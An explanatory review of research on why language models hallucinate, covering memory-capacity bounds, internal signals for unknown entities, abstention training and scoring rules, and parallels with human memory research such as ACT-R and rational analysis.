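To test the theory, Guo and Li picked 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as "facts" and trained small transformers, with about 9,000 to 33,000 weights, to score these high and all other strings low. Some of the other strings scored as high as the facts, as the theory predicts. In the model with one weight per fact, the scores differed by about 12% more than the minimum for its error rates. When training put more emphasis on recognising the facts, the model wrongly accepted many more of the other strings. When training put little emphasis on recognising the facts, both sets of scores spread out, which the theory doesn't predict.

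Guo and Li also trained Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model, with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The facts were either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. All 12 runs were 14 to 22% above the theoretical minimum. Pretraining sped up learning but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off, even for the ISBNs, which are not completely random.

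These models had a simpler task than a chatbot. They trained on examples labelled true or false and only had to judge them. Pretraining text has no such labels, and a chatbot has to produce an answer. Guo and Li argue that their limit applies to any decision that uses a cutoff on a score, including a model's probability of generating a claim. Still, a false claim that a model would accept becomes a hallucination only if the model produces it.

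### Facts stored too coarsely

Lack of coverage and lack of storage can both cause errors in the same model. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, separate them in a single formula. Suppose there are $N$ possible questions, each with $K$ possible answers, and the right answers are random. A model sees the answers to $M$ of the questions, stores what it has learned in $B$ bits and has to answer every question. If $c = M/N$ is the share of questions whose answers it has seen, its error rate $\mathcal{E}$ satisfies

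$$\mathcal{E} \;\geq\; c\,D(B/M) + (1 - c)\,\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

In the first term, $D(r)$ is the lowest possible error rate on seen facts with $r$ bits per fact. The second term covers unseen questions, where the model can only guess. The formula underestimates the model's error because it doesn't count the memory needed to store which questions the model has seen.

With ten possible answers, perfect recall takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits per fact, so 160 bits are enough for 48 facts. Wang and colleagues calculated what happens if a model with 160 bits sees more facts than that, out of 5,000 possible questions:

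| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error on seen facts | Error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 78.7% | 85.5% |

As the model sees more facts, it makes more errors on the facts it has seen but fewer errors overall. If it stored 48 facts perfectly and guessed the rest, its overall error rate would be 89.1%. Storing many facts weakly therefore minimizes overall errors better than storing a few perfectly, even though no single answer is then reliable.

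Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models. They used LoRA to teach Qwen3-8B invented names, each paired with a random digit. Errors increased with the number of pairs, and when LoRA added more weights, the increase began at a larger number of pairs. A larger model began to fail on reworded questions before direct ones. The error rate on names the model had never seen stayed near 90%, as expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of added weights is only a rough substitute for $B$. Some of the errors may also come from difficulties in training rather than a lack of room.

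### Rules take up room

A language model also has to store grammar, arithmetic and other general rules. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the information that a model retains from training into rules, arbitrary facts, and a record of which examples were in the training text. All three share the same limited capacity. Suppose a model has 10,000 bits for 1,000 arbitrary facts and recalls them all. By the paper's formula, it must wrongly accept at least $2^{-10}$ of the false claims, or about 0.1%. If rules take up half of those bits, the minimum rises to $2^{-5}$, or about 3%.

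Xu and colleagues trained small transformers on coded relationships that followed rules. An everyday example of such a rule is that if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. The researchers kept the number of facts fixed and increased the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. For a given model size, more rules led to more false alarms about arbitrary facts. Larger models produced fewer false alarms.

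Their measure counts every false alternative that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring true fact, so a single badly learned fact can raise the count a great deal.

Learning a rule uses storage at first, but it can save more if the rule covers enough facts. A model that has learned the rule about grandmothers doesn't need to store each person's grandmother separately. When Wang and colleagues let several questions depend on the same underlying fact, their model could handle more questions before its errors increased.

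### Two bits per weight

Guo and Li estimate that their small transformers stored close to 2 bits per weight, which agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found for models that memorised random data. The LoRA runs stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added weight.

Two bits per weight would give a large model plenty of room for facts. DeepSeek-V3, with 600 billion weights, would have 1.2 trillion bits. By Guo and Li's formula, accepting only one in a million false claims takes about 20 bits per fact, so the model would have room for about 60 billion facts. Seven million encyclopedia articles with 1,000 facts each would use less than an eighth of that.

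Real models probably have much less capacity for arbitrary facts. Guo and Li argue that training discourages memorising single examples and favours general patterns, because these reduce the penalty most. They cite an experiment by Pan, Wang and Li with 400,000 invented profiles. The largest model, with about 253 million weights, reached about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training, and a model with 7.2 million weights was wrong about almost all of them. The difference suggests that size matters, but the larger model may also have needed more repetitions.

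Storage seems to limit small models much more than large ones, since the strongest models encoded nearly all the facts in WikiProfile and the smallest Gemma model encoded only a small share. Lack of storage therefore can't explain most of the errors frontier models make about fairly prominent facts, though it could still matter for obscure ones.

However, high encoding rates don't refute Guo and Li's theory. Under their theory, the best a model with limited memory can do is recall every fact but also accept some false claims. WikiProfile's encoding tasks can't detect this because they measured only how often models reproduced true facts. A better test would give a model many false versions of facts it has stored and measure how often it is as confident about them as about the originals. If Guo and Li are right, each additional bit of memory per fact should halve that rate.

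## Why models answer when they do not know

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain. The singleton bound explains why a base model would invent such expansions, but these chatbots had been further trained as assistants and can say "I don't know".

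A model can decline at the right moment only if its calculations differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't, and if that difference outweighs whatever favours giving an answer. A model that invents an expansion for the abbreviation PGGB may have no internal signal that it lacks the fact, or the signal may be too weak to change the reply. Training could strengthen an existing signal only in the second case.

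### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some of the clearest evidence for an internal sign of whether a model knows about a subject comes from *Do I Know This Entity?*, a 2025 paper by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models the names of basketball players, films, songs and cities, and sorted the names by whether the model could supply basic facts about them. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. Many of these directions respond to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a type of word.

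Some directions responded to names the model knew facts about, and others to names it didn't. The most general directions worked for all four types of name, so they were not just detecting obscure athletes or films.

The researchers tested whether these directions affect behaviour by adding them to the model's vectors while it answered questions, a method called steering. With the "unfamiliar" direction added, the chat version of the model declined questions about well-known names. With the "familiar" direction added, it invented attributes for names it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The researchers had found the directions with autoencoders trained on the base model, so post-training seems to have taught the chat model to decline questions using a signal the base model already had.

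The "unfamiliar" direction also weakened the attention that normally carries a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt. This attention is the last step in the three-step account of recall, so the direction interferes with recall as well as encouraging a refusal.

Models usually know facts about famous names, so a direction that separates names a model knows facts about from those it doesn't could reflect only how familiar the name is and carry no information about any particular fact. This makes little difference for a question about an invented person, but it matters when a model has often read about someone without learning the detail in question.

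### Jordan, Batkin and Karpathy

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a mechanism with this weakness in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement for the model's MLPs from 30 million features, units that often respond to a single concept, and traced how the features influence each other and the reply. They checked the main links by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

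In this model, features that favour a reply like "I can't answer that" are active by default when a user asks a question. Features that respond to familiar people and things suppress these default features.

When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the name activates the familiarity features, which suppress the refusal, and the model recalls basketball. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate these features, so the refusal stays in place and the model declines to answer. When the researchers activated the features artificially, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

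The third case is Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. When asked to name one of his papers, the model gave a famous image recognition paper by three other people. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model apparently couldn't recall a paper he had written.

We can illustrate the three cases with made-up scores. Suppose the refusal starts at 4 and familiarity subtracts 5 from it. Any plausible answer of the right type gets 1, because the question raises the scores of sports or papers in general. Successful recall adds 6 to the correct answer.

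| Name | Score of refusal | Score of best answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 4 | 1 | refusal about 20 times as likely |
| Michael Jordan | −1 | 7 | right answer about 3,000 times as likely |
| Andrej Karpathy | −1 | 1 | invented answer about 7 times as likely |

In the last row the invented answer has little support of its own. It wins because nothing else is left in the competition.

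This also suggests why questions about obscure details of famous people are risky. If the question comes after the name, the vectors at the name can't depend on it, so a familiarity signal there is the same whether the question is about Jordan's sport or his dentist. Later positions could combine the name with the question and produce a more specific signal. In Karpathy's case, the request for a paper came before his name, so the vectors at his name could depend on it, but the model still gave a wrong answer.

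Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose successful cases to present, and say their diagrams simplify even those. The interventions are good evidence that this mechanism exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they don't establish what share of the model's hallucinations it causes, or whether much larger models still depend on it.

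### A late correction

The next study covers more models and far more questions. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights from five families. For each question they looked at the scores just before the first token of the reply. They took the highest-scoring token that could begin an answer, $c^*$, and the highest-scoring token that could begin a phrase such as "I don't know", $a^*$, and subtracted:

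$$\Delta = z_{c^*} - z_{a^*}.$$

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the leading answer token was about 26 times as likely as the leading token for declining. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline.

When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the unanswerable question had the lower margin 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. In those cases, the models had at least some relevant information on average and answered anyway.

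The margin is a sum of contributions from attention heads and MLPs, so Nguyen and colleagues could look for the parts that matter most. They attached an adjustable gate to each part and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates towards open in one run and towards closed in another. Most gates moved as pushed, but those on a median of 5.2% of the parts did not. The researchers call these parts the commit-abstain circuit.

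Whether the models answered or declined an unanswerable question, the running total moved towards answering through the first 80% of the layers. It then fell sharply for the questions they declined, but for those they answered it kept rising until about 90% of the way through and fell too late for the models to decline. Strengthening the parts labelled as promoting abstention cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32% to 41.5%. Even when the researchers multiplied the output of those parts by 1,000, the models still answered many unanswerable questions.

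The labels for the two kinds of parts are less exact than this account suggests. The gates sort parts by how differently they behave on answerable and unanswerable questions, regardless of which way they push overall. When the researchers removed the parts labelled as promoting commitment, models switched from declining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%). Those parts evidently help distinguish the two kinds of question rather than simply pushing for an answer. The late fall in the running total is better evidence for a late correction than the labels are.

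A small classifier given the contributions of these parts identified whether questions were answerable with 81.4% accuracy, 12.2 percentage points higher than the models' own margins. It wrongly rejected 12.7% of answerable questions, compared with 32% for the margins. The same kind of classifier given an equal number of randomly chosen parts was about 69% accurate, no better than the margins. So the selected parts carry information that is lost when the network adds up all the contributions, and a model can contain a useful sign that it doesn't know the answer without its reply reflecting that.

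It is uncertain how far this applies to forgotten birthdays. The first of the study's three question sets consists of general questions with no definite answer, the second pairs questions with passages that don't contain the answer, and the third removes one of the documents needed to answer. Only the first tests a model without documents, and nobody knows the answers to those questions, which a model may be able to tell from the topic. The study leaves out wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, and these include most of the errors described so far.

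### What a guess is worth

Post-training could teach a model to rely more on such signals. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models encourages guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model, like a student taking such an exam, can expect a higher score if it answers every question.

If two models have the same knowledge, but one says when it is unsure and the other guesses, the one that guesses will score higher on accuracy, because some of its guesses will be right and the wrong ones lose no points. Developers who choose between versions of a model by accuracy will therefore choose the one that guesses.

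The remedy is an old one from human exams. A wrong answer loses points, and the size of the penalty sets how sure one should be before answering. For a threshold $t$, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3. A model that is 50% sure would then expect $0.5 - 0.5 \times 3 = -1$ from answering, so it should decline.

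| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score, binary grading | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 50% | 0.5 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Under binary grading, even a random birthday is worth more than an honest refusal.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA to see how grading affects the score of a real improvement. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models tested, but it also lowered their accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4 and from 37% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the same developer would adopt it, because GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

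The arithmetic is correct, and most of the popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed do use binary grading, but it is hard to say how much of the guessing in today's models this explains. Their experiment shows which version a certain score would favour, but nobody trained two otherwise identical assistants under different scoring rules and compared the results. Developers also respond to the incentive very differently. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer most questions in SimpleQA Verified before Epoch AI told models to guess, which suggests that it was not built to maximise accuracy.

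### Telling a model the rules

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can decide whether to guess based on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a stated penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. All four models they tested declined more often as the confidence threshold increased. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, they still answered too often, and each would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" to every question.

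Small open models do much worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion weights on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a one-line instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly fewer questions at 90% than at 50%.

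Some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure shouldn't answer the same question when it needs to be 90% sure. In the worst case, this kind of reversal occurred on 40% of the questions.

Moon tested whether the models failed to follow the rule only because they could not estimate how likely they were to be right. The prompt gave each model its own earlier answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, and asked whether to submit the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly, the average was 0.037. Two of the larger models in the study, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to the threshold in this test, but the threshold barely changed how often they declined ordinary questions.

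Training on the rule gave mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or decline at thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but adding the harmless instruction "Keep your reply to a few words." raised this to over 90%. The model had learned when to decline only in a certain kind of prompt. A version trained at four thresholds did answer less as the threshold rose, but the same instruction still made it stop following the rule.

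In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared training a model with adding a separate selector. They first used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more probable, to teach Qwen3-14B to follow stated thresholds for when to answer. None of the changes they tried to the reward or the training schedule gave consistent gains. In the alternative approach, they left the model unchanged and trained the selector to estimate how likely each of its answers was to be right. The user saw an answer only if this estimate exceeded the threshold.

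On TriviaQA, the selector let through answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter, based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, let through answers to 20.2%, and 23% of those were wrong. On a second question set, the selector beat the filter but still scored worse than declining every question. The reinforcement learning used only 504 questions, so a developer with a larger budget might do better. Moon also found that a threshold applied outside the model worked sensibly on familiar data but could fail on another set of questions.

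These small models often contain a usable estimate of whether an answer is right, and another program can act on that estimate more reliably than the model does.

### Training on facts the model lacks

Fine-tuning can make the problem worse even when every example is true. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues sorted questions by whether a model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of facts it didn't know. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and its errors on other questions increased roughly in proportion to how many unknown facts it had learned. Stopping the training early prevented much of this increase. Kalai and colleagues add that hallucination can first fall and then rise during such training.

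One explanation is that each training example containing a fact the model does not know teaches it to guess, because training rewards a specific answer even when the model has nothing to recall. But learning new facts can also damage the model's knowledge of old ones, as Zucchet and colleagues found with invented biographies, so wrong answers to test questions could come from either cause. Fine-tuning can also reduce recall while leaving recognition almost intact, so some of the lost answers may still be in the weights.

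*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, an independent study by Kang, Wallace and colleagues from slightly earlier in the same year, supports the first explanation. They varied the answers that a model was trained to give to unfamiliar questions. The model then tended to respond to other unfamiliar questions in the same way. If it had been trained on specific answers, it gave specific answers, and if it had been trained on "I don't know", it tended to say that. R-Tuning, a method that Terven and colleagues describe, uses the same idea, with training examples that express uncertainty where the model's knowledge appears to end.

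This gives developers a practical problem, because the right reply in a training example depends on which facts the model has stored. A sample conversation that correctly gives an obscure chemist's birthday is a good example for a model that has stored the date, but it trains other models to guess.

### Right, wrong and unanswered in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduces a closed-book test that deducts points for wrong answers. It covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. The headline score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, equal to the credit for a right one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%.

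The table shows three versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The results for the first two are from the original test (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Those for the newest are from a harder version that leaves out questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and either the hallucination rate or the headline score.

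| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% |

From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the headline score did not change. Under binary grading, Fable 5.1 would score higher. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Fable 5 would score −0.6 and Fable 5.1 −4.2, both slightly worse than a program that never answers. Fable 5.2 would score about 43, even though its questions were harder.

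Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it answered partially or refused to answer. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but its hallucination rate is somewhat over half, so when it lacks an answer it still usually gives one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, so its wrong answers can't amount to more than 4% of all questions.

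A weak model can have a low rate if it declines most questions. LFM3-1.7B, third on the list at 8%, is so small that it probably does this. But Fable and Gemini are both among the strongest models available, so the contrast between them is difficult to explain by what either can store. Much of it must come from how their developers trained them to behave when unsure. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy can't reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. How models behave when unsure will therefore still matter however much they learn.

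### The feeling of knowing

People also have to judge whether they know something, and psychologists have studied that judgement separately from recall since the 1960s. In 1965, Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions. When they couldn't recall an answer, they said whether they felt they would recognise it, and then took a multiple-choice test. They did better on the questions for which they had reported this feeling of knowing, so they could judge to some extent whether they knew an answer they couldn't recall.

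A tip-of-the-tongue state is a strong form of the same experience. In 1966 Roger Brown and David McNeill read out definitions of rare words, such as "sextant", and questioned people who felt that the word was about to come to them. These people guessed its first letter correctly 57% of the time. They knew they had only part of the word and didn't put another word in its place. By contrast, the models in the experiments by Sok and colleagues had already given a wrong answer. They rarely found the right opening token themselves, but they used it when they were given it.

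People can also be quick to notice that they know nothing. In a 1981 study, Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey found that people said "don't know" faster when they had no relevant information than when they had some that didn't settle the question. They proposed that people first check whether anything relevant comes to mind, and examine it only if something does. Claude 3.5 Haiku does something roughly similar when it refuses to answer about Batkin, whose name matches nothing it has learned, but tries to recall facts about Karpathy, whose name matches a lot.

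The first check can go wrong in people too. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter (1992) had people practise unfamiliar arithmetic problems, some of them many times. Each time a problem appeared, they had under a second to decide whether to retrieve the answer from memory or work it out. Later, some problems combined a practised pair of numbers with a different operation. For example, someone who had practised 23 × 27 might see 23 + 27. People often chose to retrieve answers they had never learned. Their choice correlated with how often they had seen the numbers, not with whether they knew the answer.

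This resembles the Karpathy example, in which a familiar part of the question also produced a signal that normally goes with having the answer. In 1993, Asher Koriat proposed a competing explanation for the feeling of knowing in people. He argued that it grows with the amount of information that comes to mind, whether or not that information is correct. A model that retrieves many facts about Karpathy's work could fail for this reason too, so we can't tell from this example which explanation applies.

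A false signal has different consequences in people and models, however. Reder and Ritter's participants had only decided to search their memory, and someone who finds nothing there can still do the sum. In a model that answers without reasoning first, the same pass through the layers suppresses the refusal and chooses the first word of the answer, so there is no separate moment at which the search finds nothing.

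For a closer comparison, researchers could copy the 1992 design by training a model on invented people, varying how often each appears, and leaving out one attribute, such as the employer, for all of them. If familiarity drives the decision to answer, the model should invent an employer most often for the people who appear most often. If the model instead has an internal signal that the employer itself is missing, it should decline to answer equally often for all of them.

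## Human memory as a prediction of what will be needed

A feeling of knowing may help someone decide whether to keep trying to recall a former colleague's name, but it doesn't explain why some names come at once and others don't come at all. In the late 1980s the psychologist John Anderson looked for an explanation in people's environment. He worked out which memories would be most useful to have ready at a given moment, then checked whether those were the ones people recalled most easily.

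He called the method rational analysis. Anderson (2025), in *Rational Analysis*, an encyclopedia entry, describes six steps:

1. State the goal of the system, such as finding useful memories.
2. Describe mathematically the environment in which it pursues that goal.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on its computing.
4. Work out the best behaviour under these conditions.
5. Compare the result with experiments.
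6. If the two disagree, revise the assumptions and start again.

### When to stop searching

Anderson and Milson applied the method to memory in 1989. They compared memory to a library that has to decide which books to keep at hand. Each memory has a need probability $p$, the chance that the present situation calls for it. Examining a memory has a cost $C$, and finding the right one brings a gain $G$. As Press, Pacer and colleagues explain in *Caching Algorithms and Rational Models of Memory* (2014), the best policy is to go through memories from the highest $p$ to the lowest and stop when

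$$pG < C.$$

Suppose the gain is 50 times the effort, so that the search stops once the need probability $p$ falls below 2%. When you meet the former colleague in the street, $p$ is 30% for her name, 5% for the town she moved to, and 0.5% for the make of her old car. You recall the name and the town but not the car. The car is still in your memory, and a conversation about driving might raise its need probability above 2%.

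On this view, forgetting is often a failure to retrieve a stored memory. It saves effort, because searching through every memory would take more work than the results would justify.

### Headlines, parents and one man's email

The theory depends on how the chance of needing a memory relates to its past use. Nobody can record every demand on people's memories, so Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, used three written records: the words in *New York Times* headlines over 730 days in 1986 and 1987, the words people said to young children, and the senders of the emails Anderson received between March 1985 and December 1989. They counted each appearance of a word or sender as a demand on memory. For example, a reader who sees "Qaddafi" in a headline has to recall who he is to decide whether to read the article.

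For each item, they looked at its appearances over 100 days, or 100 utterances to a child, and checked whether it appeared again on the next day or in the next utterance. They found three patterns that also occur in human memory.

The first concerns frequency. The chance that a word would appear in the next day's headlines was almost exactly the share of the past 100 days on which it had appeared. For example, "Reagan" appeared on 52 days in one such period, and words that appeared that often had about a 52% chance of appearing on day 101. The chance was also proportional to the past share in speech and email, but it was 0.76 times that share in speech and 0.9 times in email.

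The second concerns recency. An item's odds of appearing fell as a power of the time $T$ since it last appeared. For headlines, the odds were proportional to $T^{-0.73}$, so each doubling of the absence cut them by about 40%. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory for nonsense syllables in the 1880s, found a forgetting curve of the same type. The effort he saved when relearning a list was about $47.56\,T^{-0.126}$ percent after $T$ hours, so each doubling of the delay cut it by only 8%. The theory allows this difference because it predicts only that recall odds and need odds follow the same kind of curve, not that they fall equally fast. This makes the prediction easier to satisfy.

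The third pattern is the spacing effect. In a 1976 experiment by Arthur Glenberg, people studied word pairs twice and then took a test. They did better on an early test if the two study sessions had been close together, and better on a late test if the sessions had been far apart. Anderson and Schooler picked out items that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days and found the same reversal in their chances of appearing again, in all three records. In the news, for example, a name that appeared twice in one week and then not for two months probably belongs to a story that is over, while a name that appeared twice a month apart may well come back.

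One man's inbox and two years of headlines are a narrow sample of what people need to remember. Critics such as Herbert Simon also objected that a theorist can invent assumptions about the environment to fit the results, and Anderson concedes that most rational analyses lack hard evidence about the real environment. He regards the headline study as an exception, though it had too little data to yield exact predictions for experiments.

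Anderson, Schooler and three colleagues later studied tweets from popular sources and comments on popular Reddit forums. *The environmental basis of memory* (2023) reports that the two collections had very similar statistics, which also agreed with the earlier studies. But none of the mathematical models of memory the researchers tried predicted the detailed patterns well. A new model based on the 1989 theory did better, both on the text and on a wide variety of memory experiments. It depends heavily on an item's range, the span of time over which the item occurs. Twenty mentions spread over a year and twenty in one week have the same frequency but very different ranges.

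A model that researchers revise after seeing the data should also predict something new. *A More Rational Theory of Memory?*, a conference abstract, describes a program that uses Twitter and Reddit statistics to predict, before an experiment, how quickly people will recognise items. *Optimal policies for free recall* (Zhang, Griffiths and Norman, 2022) reports a different kind of test. The researchers assumed an existing model of memory search and calculated the best way to recall a list under it. The best strategy was to start at the beginning and work forwards, and the people who recalled the most words did this more than others.

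### Adding up exposures

Anderson built these ideas into ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition. Each memory in ACT-R has an activation, which determines how likely and how fast a person is to retrieve it. Its first part, the base level, depends on past exposures:

$$B_i = \ln\left(\sum_k t_k^{-d}\right).$$

Here $t_k$ is the age of the $k$-th exposure to memory $i$, and $d$, usually 0.5, sets the speed of decay. Suppose you came across a fact 1, 4 and 16 days ago. The exposures contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the base level is $\ln 1.75 \approx 0.56$. With only the oldest exposure, it would be $\ln 0.25 \approx -1.39$. If we read activation as the log-odds that you will need the fact, the two newer exposures raise the odds sevenfold.

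This formula covers frequency and recency but not spacing. With a single value of $d$, moving the first exposure further into the past always lowers the sum. Anderson and Schooler had avoided the problem in 1991 by giving each exposure its own rate of decay, which is faster if the exposure comes soon after the previous one. With $g_k$ for the gap before exposure $k$, their rule was

$$d_k = \max\left(d_1,\; 0.61\,g_k^{-d_1}\right),$$

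and they set $d_1$ to 0.125 to reproduce Glenberg's experiment. Measuring time in days for illustration, we get these strengths (the sum before taking the logarithm):

| Gap between two exposures | Strength 1 day after the second | Strength 100 days after the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.92 | 0.62 |
| 30 days | 1.65 | 0.70 |

Repetitions separated by a short gap produce a stronger memory after a day than those separated by a longer gap, but a weaker one after 100 days. Anderson and Schooler admit that the exact form of their rule is somewhat arbitrary, so it describes this spacing effect more than it explains it.

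The second part of activation comes from the present context. In the version that Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) give in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, the whole formula is

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}.$$

Each cue $j$ has a weight $W_j$, its share of a fixed amount of attention, and a link to memory $i$ of strength $S_{ji}$. The link is weaker if the cue also belongs to many other facts, which is how ACT-R accounts for the fan effect. If the words "Dante" and "born" together add 2 to the activation of "Florence", they multiply the odds by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, slightly more than the two recent exposures did in the example above.

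Adding the two parts assumes that history and context affect the odds independently. In four experiments reported in *Recency and Context*, people's behavior contradicted this assumption, but the theory, combined with statistics from the *New York Times*, still accounted for 94% of the variation in the results.

### From headlines to next tokens

Anderson and Schooler measured how well past headlines predict the words in the next one. A language model trained on headlines would have nearly the same task, since its training loss is low only if its probabilities match how often each word follows a given context. Cao and colleagues also connect predicting which information a person will need with predicting the next token.

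A reader who sees "Qaddafi" already has the word and needs the facts about him, whereas a model in training has to predict the word itself. The model needs a fact only when the text states or depends on it, as in a sentence about where Dante was born.

Frequency should therefore affect recall in both people and models, and it does. Counts of web documents predict which facts a model recalls, and *An Ecological Model of Memory and Inferences* uses a similar measure for people. It estimates how often people encounter information from how often that information appears on the internet, then uses ACT-R's memory equations to predict what people know about real-world objects and how quickly they recall it.

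Context also adds to a score in both ACT-R and transformers. In ACT-R, each cue adds to the log-odds that a memory will be needed. In transformers, Chughtai and colleagues found that attention heads use the subject and the relation to add to the score of "Italy". But ACT-R has a separate term for a memory's history, and nobody has found a separate record of past exposures in a transformer's weights. How often a fact appeared in training affects all the weights that contribute to the answer.

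Cao and colleagues compared models directly with people. They used the log-odds of "old" against "new" as a counterpart to activation, without assuming that the mechanisms are the same. Repetition helped the models, as it helps people, while the order of the items mattered less. Because the facts were presented in the prompt, these results don't test recall from the weights.

### An owl in the cipher

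*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) is the most developed rational analysis of language models. It replaces Anderson's goal, environment and computational limits with a model's training task, training text and architecture. The training task is next-token prediction, also called autoregression. McCoy and colleagues argued that a system shaped by this task would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the question has only one right answer and its likelihood should make no difference.

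Their main example is a cipher called rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words. As expected, its errors favoured more likely wording. The correct decoding of one message was a question about people building "a bridge of their owl", but GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl".

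McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor on the right is how well a decoded sentence fits the cipher text. A perfect decoder would give every wrong sentence a fit of zero, so the second factor, how likely the sentence is in general, would have no influence. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some wrong sentences a fit above zero. Suppose the fit favours "owl" over "own" by 100 to 1, but ordinary text favours "own" in that position by 1,000 to 1. Together, the two factors favour "own" by 10 to 1. With a rarer cipher, which moves letters ten places, GPT-4 sometimes produced famous lines unrelated to the message, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

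In rot-13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because 13 is half the alphabet. GPT-4 still decoded ordinary sentences correctly 51% of the time and encoded them correctly only 21% of the time, so the difficulty of the operation doesn't explain the difference. Encoding has to produce gibberish, which is very unlikely text.

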